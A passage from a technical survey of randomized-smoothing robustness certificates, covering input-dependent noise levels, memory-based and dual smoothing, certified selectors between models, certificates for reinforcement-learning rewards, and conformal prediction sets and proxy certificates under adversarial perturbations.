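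The improvement is large only when the noise is strong compared with the object. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.8 and a cloud of norm 0.01, the tighter certificate covers a uniform stretching of the cloud up to an ℓ₂ change of 0.73, compared with about 0.4 for the orbit-based one. When the cloud is much larger than the noise, its orientation can still be recovered from each noisy copy, and the best-fitting rotation dominates the average over rotations. This is the usual situation, because noise weak enough to keep accuracy above 50 per cent was small relative to the average norms of both test sets, 10.67 and 19.17. In the rotation tests at σ = 0.1, there was no altered input that only the tighter certificate could cover.

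## Can the noise level or the model depend on the input?

The usual certificates require every input to receive noise from the same distribution. The noise level σ is therefore a compromise, because weak noise favours accuracy but large radii need strong noise. The best level also differs from image to image. An input far from any decision boundary tolerates strong noise, while one close to a boundary may get the wrong label unless the noise is weak. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, searched for the σ that gives each image the largest radius. It was 0.368 for one image, instead of the fixed 0.5, and 0.423 for another, instead of 0.25. However, choosing σ separately for each input and putting it into the usual formula doesn't give a valid certificate, because the formula assumes that σ is the same for every input.

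Letting the noise level depend on the input can produce a false certificate. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier g returns B within 0.3 of 1 and A everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 1, A gets 85.5 per cent of the votes and the certified radius is 1.06, which covers x = 1. If the system uses σ = 0.1 for inputs within 0.2 of 1 and σ = 1 for all others, B gets 99.7 per cent of the votes at x = 1, so the label changes inside the certified radius.

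The radius of 1.06 is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 1 everywhere. That classifier returns A at the point 1 with 76 per cent of the votes. But the system in use is a different classifier, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because the proof requires the same noise around x and x'. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that three of the first four papers on input-dependent noise claimed certificates without a valid proof.

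### Remembering earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues fix the problem by adding a memory that stores every classified input with its label and certified ball. The system compares each new input with the stored ones. Suppose it has classified the point 0 and stored the label A with a radius of 1.06. If the point 1 arrives next, its own votes would give the label B, but it lies inside the stored ball, so the system returns A. It then stores a ball around 1 with a radius of 0.06, which fits inside the old one.

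If the point 1.1 arrives instead, it keeps the label B because it lies outside the stored ball. Its radius would be 0.2, but a ball of that size would overlap the one around 0, so the system cuts the radius to 0.04. Overlapping balls with the same label can stay as they are.

Once the system has certified an input, the memory guarantees that every later input in the ball around it gets the same label. The answers therefore depend on the order of the queries. The point 1 gets the label B if it arrives first and A if the point 0 arrives first.

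This matters when the attacker's version arrives before the original, as it usually would in practice. Suppose the original is the point 1, and an attacker changes it to 0 before the system has seen either. The system returns A with a radius of 1.06, which covers the original. Without the attack, the system would have returned B, so the attack changed the label without the certificate showing it.

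The guarantee about later inputs doesn't depend on the votes, because the system enforces it by copying the stored label. A system that ran g once and stored a ball of radius 5 around each input could give the same guarantee, provided it also shrank overlapping balls with different labels. The certified radius only determines how far from each input the system copies the label.

A similar method by Wang and colleagues divides the input space into regions with constant noise as inputs arrive. Súkeník and colleagues object that the result depends on the order of the inputs, so an attacker could submit them in an unfavourable order. A face-recognition camera at a secure building would also have to keep the same memory for its whole working life, because restarting it would let an attacker target predictions from earlier sessions.

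The reported gains are large. For networks trained with plain noise, Alfarra and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 from 40.1 to 47.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent on ImageNet. When they also tuned the noise for each image during training, the figures rose to 50.4 and 58.4 per cent. Eiras and colleagues, whose ellipsoids come from tuning a separate noise level for every coordinate, use the same kind of memory. They report these certified accuracies for an ImageNet classifier trained with plain noise:

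| ℓ₂ radius | Fixed noise | One tuned level per image | Tuned level per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 59% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24% | 42% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 15% | 29% |

Only the first column describes a classifier whose answers don't depend on earlier queries. The guarantees in the other two columns hold against attacks that arrive after the clean image, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

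In the experiments of Alfarra and colleagues, the memory never changed an answer, because no two test images with different labels had overlapping balls. Eiras and colleagues found a few overlaps and counted them as abstentions. Ordinary test images usually lie far apart compared with the certified radii, so we would expect few conflicts. These results don't show what would happen under attack, since an attacker chooses inputs close to the original.

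Tuning and certifying one ImageNet image took 147 seconds with a separate noise level for each coordinate, compared with 109.5 seconds for fixed noise. Searching the memory also takes longer as the number of stored inputs grows. Eiras and colleagues therefore recommend their method for offline use. They suggest emptying the memory whenever the developer updates the model, which would also end all the guarantees that relied on the stored inputs.

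### Noise that changes slowly

Súkeník and colleagues instead extend the proof to cover two different noise levels. When the noise at x' is weaker than at x, the worst classifier returns the competing label inside a large ball and y outside it, rather than splitting the space into two half-spaces. When the noise at x' is stronger, the two labels swap.

In high dimension, such classifiers are very sensitive to small changes in σ. Suppose x is a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3072 numbers, and g returns B if a noisy copy lies within 27.0 of x and A otherwise. At σ = 0.5 the noise has a typical length of 27.7, so A gets about 98 per cent of the votes and the usual formula certifies a radius of 1.0. If an input right next to x has σ = 0.475, the typical length falls to 26.3 and B gets about 98 per cent of the votes, so the label changes even though the noise is only 5 per cent weaker.

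Let ρ be the noise level at x' divided by the level at x. For ρ below 1, Súkeník and colleagues prove that the vote share can't certify x', however close it is to x, if

ln(ρ²) + 1 − ρ² < 2 ln(1 − q) / d

where d is the number of coordinates. This gives the following lower limits on ρ:

| Vote share q | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
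| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

These limits are necessary but not sufficient. An input at some distance from x must have noise even closer to the original level, because shifting the input also makes the two noise distributions easier to tell apart.

A certificate is still possible if σ changes slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues require that

| ln σ(x') − ln σ(x) | ≤ r · ‖x' − x‖₂

for some small rate r. At a distance R from x, the noise level must then lie between σe^(−rR) and σe^(rR). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, so the certified radius is the largest R at which y keeps its majority in both cases.

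For small r and large d, a normal approximation gives

R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(q) / √(1 + 2dr²σ²)

The numerator is the ordinary radius, and the denominator accounts for the reduction caused by letting the noise vary. With r = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the radius shrinks by about 0.4 per cent at σ = 0.12 and 7 per cent at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the same rate would shrink it by about two thirds. Images with more pixels lie farther apart, so σ can change more between them, but they also need stronger noise for comparable protection. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the permissible relative difference in σ between two typical images still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

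In the experiments, σ grows with an input's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated inputs tend to lie far from decision boundaries. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, the average noise was only about 5 per cent above the base level. Compared with fixed noise, this improved certified accuracy at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly at large radii, but generally reduced it at 0.5, as expected from the approximation. Accuracy on clean images didn't change significantly. The calculation was too numerically unstable to run on ImageNet.

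### Certifying the choice of noise

Dual Randomized Smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, lets the noise level change sharply but certifies a prediction only where the level stays the same. Suppose the system chooses the same σ for every input within a distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary certificate at that σ has radius R_c. Then the label stays the same within

R = min(R_σ, R_c)

Any x' in both balls receives the same noise as x, so the system acts there like the fixed-noise classifier that the ordinary certificate describes. In the one-dimensional example, σ is constant within 0.8 of the point 0, so the correct radius is 0.8 instead of 1.06, and the label does change at a distance of 0.8.

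Sun and colleagues say they avoid the limits described by Súkeník and colleagues by using a proof based on how fast the vote share can change. The half-space proof would work just as well, because the method never compares different noise levels.

Sun and colleagues obtain R_σ by training a second network to choose from a few noise levels and smoothing it too, so that its choice comes with a certified radius. On CIFAR-10 the options are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The selector always uses noise of 1.0, which is at least as strong as any of the options, so that the cap that sampling puts on its certified radius doesn't limit the final radius. Each of the two certificates gets half of the permitted error probability. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 1 and an estimated vote share of 0.99, halving the error probability lowers the radius only from 2.290 to 2.288.

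Smoothing the selector also prevents it from choosing a different noise level for a very small region. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the selector network chooses weak noise only within 0.2 of the point 1. Under selector noise of 1.0, the weak level receives at most 16 per cent of the votes, so the system uses σ = 1 everywhere. More generally, the selector has to recognise from very noisy copies which images need weak noise.

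To train it, Sun and colleagues first estimate each training image's certified radius at every noise level, using 100 copies. On ImageNet, this step took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards. They then test the method with the original denoising classifier and with a version fine-tuned to the selected noise levels. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image, where the fixed levels use the original classifier:

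| ℓ₂ radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Dual, original classifier | Dual, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 17.8% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% |

With the original classifier, the selected noise did worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.25. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap and put the method ahead at radii of 1.75 and above, but the fixed levels were tested without fine-tuning. The zeros for σ = 0.5 come from the sampling cap.

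On ImageNet, the fine-tuned version certified 60.6 per cent of images at radius 0.5, 48.0 per cent at 1.0 and 17.0 per cent at 2.0. The best fixed noise level at each radius certified 64.4, 52.4 and 24.0 per cent. A defender who knows the attacker's budget can therefore do better on ImageNet by choosing one noise level for that budget. Dual smoothing is more useful when the budget is unknown, because it gives some protection at every radius and loses less accuracy than using strong noise on every input.

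Sun and colleagues also compare their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, with an earlier one by Jeong and Shin, which uses the strongest noise level that can certify each input. At radius 0.5, the dual method certified 45.3 per cent of images on CIFAR-10 and 60.6 per cent on ImageNet, against 39.2 and 55.8 per cent for the earlier method. But the earlier method was more accurate on clean images, and at radius 2.0 on ImageNet it certified 25.2 per cent against 17.0. The dual method took 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, about 60 per cent longer than ordinary smoothing.

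### Choosing between models

The same argument works if the selector chooses between different models. Let H_s be a set of inputs on which the selector makes the same choice as at x, and let H be the guaranteed set of the chosen model. The system's label is then the same throughout H_s ∩ H. We take the intersection because the selector must choose the same model at x' and that model must return the same label, whereas for two certificates of the same fixed classifier we can take the union.

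Sun and colleagues used this to combine two models, one specialised for σ = 0.25 and the other for σ = 1.0. Replacing both with stronger models improved the combined system, and only the selector needed retraining. But within each group of inputs, the system can't do better than the model assigned to that group.

*Robust and Accurate* (2022) combines a smoothed model with a more accurate standard model on ImageNet. Its system, ACES, chooses between them using a certified selector based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. When the selector chooses the smoothed model, the prediction is guaranteed on the intersection of the selector's certified set and the smoothed model's certified set. When it chooses the standard model, the system may be more accurate, but the label has no guarantee, even if the selector's choice is certified.

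The selector needs its own certificate because an attacker could otherwise alter the input until the selector switches to the standard model, and then attack that model. Certified accuracy is at most the share of inputs that go to the smoothed model and get the correct label. Sending more inputs to the standard model can improve clean accuracy but leaves fewer predictions with a guarantee.

A defender doesn't need a certified selector if all the models agree. If every model returns y at x', the system returns y whichever model it chooses, so its prediction is guaranteed on the intersection of the models' guaranteed sets. In the one-dimensional example, the exact certified radius at the point 0 is 0.7 for the classifier with σ = 0.1 and 1.06 for the one with σ = 1, so the system returns A within 0.7 of that point under any rule for choosing between them. But with 100,000 noisy copies, the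 sampling cap reduces the smaller radius to 0.38. A certified selector avoids this loss because the system then needs a certificate only for the noise level it uses.

### Combining noisy steps

Dual Randomized Smoothing can certify a prediction only if the selector's choice is stable. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, by Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), removes this requirement. It treats the first step and the final classification as a single random computation and uses differential privacy to bound how much an attack can change the distribution of final labels. Lecuyer, a co-author, had earlier used the same theory in PixelDP, which gave the first smoothing certificates.

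Suppose the first step receives the image with noise of strength σ₁ and computes a mask meant to keep the important pixels. The second step receives only those pixels, with fresh noise of strength σ₂, and the base classifier uses both noisy images to choose a label. Each repetition draws new noise and may produce a different mask. The vote counts only the final labels.

If the mask were fixed, we could treat the two noisy images as one long Gaussian input. After dividing each part by its noise strength, an attack that changes the image by δ shifts this long input by

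μ = √( ‖δ‖₂² / σ₁² + ‖δ_mask‖₂² / σ₂² )

where δ_mask is the part of the change inside the mask. By the half-space calculation, the vote share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − μ). The composition theorem from differential privacy extends this bound to masks that depend on the first noisy image, provided μ is calculated for the worst mask the first step could produce. The prediction is safe if μ is below Φ⁻¹(q).

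Masking helps against ℓ∞ attacks, where the attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ₂ length of such a change is at most ε√d over the whole image, and at most half that over a mask that keeps a quarter of the values. The second step can therefore use half as much noise for the same share of the noise budget.

For a CIFAR-10 image, a single step with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.99 certifies changes of about 5 grey levels per pixel value. Two steps give the same guarantee with noise of 0.71 on the whole image and 0.35 on the selected quarter. A suitably weighted average of the two noisy versions reduces the noise in that quarter to 0.32, well below the single step's 0.5. The other pixels keep noise of 0.71, so the method gains accuracy only if the first step can find the important pixels despite the noise.

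This advantage disappears against an ℓ₂ attacker, because the whole change can fall inside the mask. Two full images with noise of 0.71 then provide no more information than one with noise of 0.5. Sun and colleagues criticise the method for not generalising to ℓ₂ attacks and for splitting a fixed noise budget, which limits how far it can adapt to each input. The composition theorem does cover ℓ₂ attacks, but masking does not help against them. If the first step could also choose σ₂, the certificate would have to allow for the weakest noise that step might choose.

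Khilji and colleagues extend this kind of composition to any finite number of steps, where each shift can depend on what happened earlier. They require the total squared shift, measured relative to the noise, to stay within a limit along every possible sequence of outcomes.

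## Can certificates guarantee a total reward or a set of labels?

A robot or a game-playing program makes a long series of predictions, and each action it takes affects what it observes next. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent earns rewards for its actions and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from an observation. An attacker who alters the observations tries to lower the total reward.

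Base certificates guarantee that an attack leaves the total reward unchanged if every altered observation lies inside the guaranteed set for its step. The agent then takes the same first action as it would have without the attack, so it reaches the same second state, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. If even one altered observation lies outside its set, the guarantee no longer holds, because the agent may take a different action and reach states for which nobody has computed a certificate.

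### Following every action the attacker could cause

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, continue past such a step by following every action the attacker could cause there. Their agents use Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. They smooth these estimates by averaging them over noisy copies of the observation. When rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an average obeys the same bound as a vote share. If Q₁ is the highest rescaled average and Q₂ that of some other action, the attacker can cause that action only by changing the observation by at least

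r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂) ]

Suppose σ = 1 and three actions have averages of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The attacker needs a change of at least 0.14 to cause the second action and 0.39 to cause the third. With a budget of 0.2 at each step, only the first two actions are possible.

The search tries every possible action from the starting state, continues from each resulting state, and records the lowest total reward. It then raises the budget to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the search tree. The result is a list of budgets, each with a lower bound on the agent's total reward under any attack within that budget. These bounds hold only for the chosen starting state and only if the game is deterministic.

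The number of paths can grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million paths, and Wu and colleagues run the network on 10,000 noisy copies for every state they explore. They save work by storing states they have already evaluated and, when rewards can't be negative, by abandoning paths whose reward already exceeds the lowest total found. They searched 200 steps ahead in the Atari games Pong and Freeway, but only 10 in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a motorway driving simulation, where rewards come at almost every step.

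The search by Wu and colleagues has a weak confidence guarantee. Each state has an error probability of α = 0.05, and they put the confidence of the whole search at (1 − α)^N, where N is the number of explored states that the attacker can alter. They expect N to be small in practice, but their attacker may alter every observation, so even a single path of 200 steps gives a confidence of only about 0.004 per cent. Bonferroni's correction would fix this by dividing the 5 per cent among all the bounds. With a million bounds, the margin of error on each would widen only from 1.2 to 2.9 per cent of the range of values.

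The proof also assumes that the agent uses the exact averages. The real agent estimates them from a sample at every step and never abstains. Near the edge of a certified radius, two actions may have almost equal averages, so the agent may take the wrong one.

Wu and colleagues used this method to compare agents from nine training methods. Freeway agents had much stronger guarantees than Pong agents. In Pong, the search gave a useful bound only for weak noise and small budgets. Noise of 0.01 to 0.03, on pixel values from 0 to 1, suited most agents. At σ = 0.03, sampling alone limits the certified radius to about 0.07, equivalent to changing one pixel value by 17 grey levels. In Freeway, three agents played as well as before even at σ = 4, so they may depend little on the picture. An agent that ignores its observations is perfectly robust, and in a deterministic game it can still win by repeating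 a memorised sequence of actions.

### Certifying the total reward directly

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) treats a whole episode, or one run of the game, as a single prediction. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation once and acts on the result. The event "the total reward is at least v" replaces the label y, and its probability p without an attack replaces the vote share. The attacker has one ℓ₂ budget B for the whole episode and can use it on the few observations that matter most, such as those just before the ball reaches the paddle.

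The ordinary proof fails because the attacker can adapt. The noise on the first observation influences the agent's first action, so an attacker who sees that action learns something about the noise and can choose the second change accordingly. The half-space calculation requires the two noisy observations to jointly follow the original Gaussian distribution moved by a fixed amount, but here the shift in the second observation depends on the first noisy observation.

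Kumar and colleagues repair the proof with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, working backwards from the last step. The earlier steps are already fixed by then, so the attacker's last change is a fixed vector. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so only the length of this vector matters. In the worst case, the attacker uses all of the budget left over from the earlier changes, which determines the length.

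Now consider the last two changes together, just before the attacker makes the first of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, they amount to a single shift as long as the budget remaining at that point. The worst case is therefore no different if the attacker spends all of it on the earlier step and nothing on the last. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, before the attacker has any noise to adapt to. The probability of reaching the reward v under attack is then at least

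Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This is the static formula with B in place of the distance between x and x'. An agent that wins 95 per cent of its games with noise but no attack wins at least 74 per cent against an attacker with B = σ and at least 36 per cent when B = 2σ. The bound is tight because Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attacker achieves exactly this reduction. The multi-step guarantee of Khilji and colleagues is similar, with their limit on the total squared shift in place of B².

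The two methods give different guarantees:

| | CROP's search | Policy smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | ε at every step | B for the whole episode |
| Noisy copies per step in use | 10,000 | 1 |
| Work to certify | Search of all reachable states | 10,000 episodes |
| Guarantee | Lowest total reward from one starting state | Average total reward over episodes |

Wu and colleagues also tried adding noise to whole episodes, but they acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does. An attacker with a budget of ε at each of H steps has a total budget of at most ε√H, and substituting this for B gives the same formula that Wu and colleagues use to bound percentiles of the reward. The bound becomes weak in long games. Over 500 steps, a budget of only 0.1σ per step gives B = 2.24σ, which guarantees only that the median reward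 under attack is at least the 1.3rd percentile of the reward without an attack.

### What the reward experiments showed

Applying the theorem to every possible total gives a bound on the average reward. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The average total is therefore the sum of 200 probabilities, one for surviving to each step, and the formula gives a lower bound for each.

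Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents on CartPole, a single round of Pong, 250 steps of Freeway, and Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley. Their bounds hold with 95 per cent confidence. In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's certified average reward, which is a lower bound on its average under any attack, was higher than the reward an undefended agent achieved under attack. An episode of one-round Pong took just under half a second, so playing 10,000 episodes took a little over an hour on one graphics card.

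The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. This could mean either that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak. Kumar and colleagues point out that these agents are hard to attack because each action depends on a single draw of noise that the attacker can't predict.

In a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points, the method's certified reward no longer exceeded what the undefended agent achieved under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that one early change can affect every later reward in their proof's worst-case game, while a lost round in Pong has little effect on the next.

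Sampling probably makes this worse. The certificate for the full game uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of scores at once. With 10,000 games, this bound allows a 1.4 per cent chance of the worst possible score even if that score never occurred. An attack with B = 2σ could raise that chance to 42 per cent. Separate Clopper–Pearson bounds for each possible score, like those used for CartPole, would reduce the 42 per cent to about 11 per cent.

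### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true label with a given probability, such as 90 per cent. It needs a score for each label, for example the probability the model assigns to it, and labelled calibration inputs that the model wasn't trained on.

Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs, and we take the tenth lowest of their true labels' scores as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means the 99 inputs and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The score of the new input's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The set misses the true label only when that score is among the lowest ten, which happens at most 10 per cent of the time.

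An attacker breaks exchangeability. The calibration inputs are clean, but the attacker chooses the new input so that its true label gets a low score. The set may then miss the true label far more than 10 per cent of the time.

In 2022, Gendler and colleagues proposed restoring the guarantee by smoothing the score. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and we average it over Gaussian noise, an attack of size ε can't lower an average of s below Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ). We therefore lower the threshold by this formula, so that any label in the set for the clean input under the old threshold stays in the set for the altered input. For example, with ε = 0.5σ, a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.09. If four labels have average scores of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set grows from two labels to three.

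Estimating the averages takes many noisy copies. With 1000 classes and 1000 copies, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives each score a margin of error of 0.08 if all the bounds must hold at once with 99.9 per cent confidence. Allowing for this error lowers the threshold from 0.09 to below 0.01, which would admit many more labels. With 10,000 copies, the threshold would be 0.06.

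Zargarbashi and Bojchevski simplified the method in 2025 by turning the score into a vote. A noisy copy counts as a vote for a label if the label's score on that copy exceeds a fixed level, and the set contains every label that gets votes from a large enough share of the copies. The required share is the same for every input and label, so one calculation corrects it for attacks.

### Calibrating for a higher coverage

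A single noisy copy of each input can be enough to certify a set of labels if we apply the smoothing bound to the set's coverage, the probability that it contains the true label. This idea comes from earlier work on conformal sets, and Zargarbashi and colleagues extend it to other kinds of error.

Suppose we calibrate on one noisy copy of each input and build each new set from one noisy copy as well. For a particular clean input, the set then contains the true label with some probability c over the noise. For an altered version, this probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ). This expression is a convex function of c, so its average over all inputs is at least its value at the average c. We can therefore keep 90 per cent coverage under attack by calibrating for a higher coverage on clean inputs:

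| Attack size ε | Coverage needed on clean inputs | Fewest calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.25σ | 93.7% | 15 |
| 0.5σ | 96.3% | 26 |
| σ | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2σ | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

In the example with 99 calibration inputs, allowing for an attack of 0.5σ lowers the threshold from the tenth lowest score to the third lowest. If the third lowest score is 0.04, an input whose noisy copy has label scores of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets all four labels instead of two. The set also depends on the random noise, so the same input may get a different set if the noise is drawn again.

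### Replacing the certificate with a proxy

Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same reasoning for a fast test they call a proxy certificate. The test adds noise to an input once, runs the network, and accepts the prediction if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold λ.

To choose λ, they run the ordinary certificate on 200 to 500 clean calibration images, which need no labels. Approving a certified prediction can't be a mistake, so only approvals of uncertified ones count as possible errors. For an attack radius r and a permitted error rate α, they choose the smallest λ for which

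(1 + number of uncertified images approved) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ )

The right-hand side is below α because an attacker can try to make the proxy approve more often. With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7 per cent at a radius of 0.14, so with 500 calibration images the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified images. At a radius of 0.5, it may approve only one. At 0.75, the limit is 0.08 per cent, and 500 images are too few for any threshold to meet it.

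At a radius of 0.25, the certificate covered 64.9 per cent of an ImageNet classifier's predictions and the proxy approved 46.3 per cent. At 0.5, these fell to 54.7 and 29.0 per cent. At 0.75, the certificate still covered 45.5 per cent, but there was no result for the proxy. More work during calibration helps the proxy. With a larger network and 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, it approved 38.9 per cent of predictions at 0.75, compared with 59.8 per cent for the certificate. The proxy still needed only one run to approve the prediction for each new image.

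A system can also run the full certificate only when the proxy rejects a prediction. At a radius of 0.14, this reduces the average number of runs per image from 2000 to 829. The system then accepts 72.35 per cent of predictions, compared with 70.06 per cent for the certificate alone. The proxy approved the extra 2.29 per cent without a certificate, so the higher figure doesn't mean that more predictions are provably stable.

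The error rate α limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, not as a share of approvals. When the proxy approves few predictions, a large proportion of those approvals may therefore lack a certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a news classifier against an attacker who inserts words or parts of words. With five insertions allowed, the proxy approved 4.5 per cent of all predictions, including 3.3 per cent that had no certificate. The error rate was below the permitted 5 per cent, yet nearly three quarters of the approvals were uncertified. Some of these predictions may still be stable, because the certificate in this test also covers deletions and substitutions, which makes it stricter than necessary.

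### Guarantees per input, per episode and on average

A base certificate holds for its input, even if an attacker chose that input because it looked vulnerable. CROP's search similarly applies to one starting state. Policy smoothing instead guarantees an average over the noise and the randomness of the game, so an agent with a certified win rate of 74 per cent can still lose any particular game.

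The guarantees of conformal sets and proxy certificates are also averages over inputs. Sets with 90 per cent coverage can still miss the true label every time in classes that make up a tenth of the data. The attacker may alter each input, but the guarantees hold only if the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive. Someone who repeatedly submits the same vulnerable image can push the error rate above the stated level. If the distribution of clean inputs changes, the developer has to calibrate again.

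Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest proxy certificates for tasks that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. Unlike a base certificate, a conformal set also comes with a guarantee about the true label. For example, if a classifier mistakes every wolf for a husky, calibration on labelled wolves would reveal the mistake and add "wolf" to the sets.
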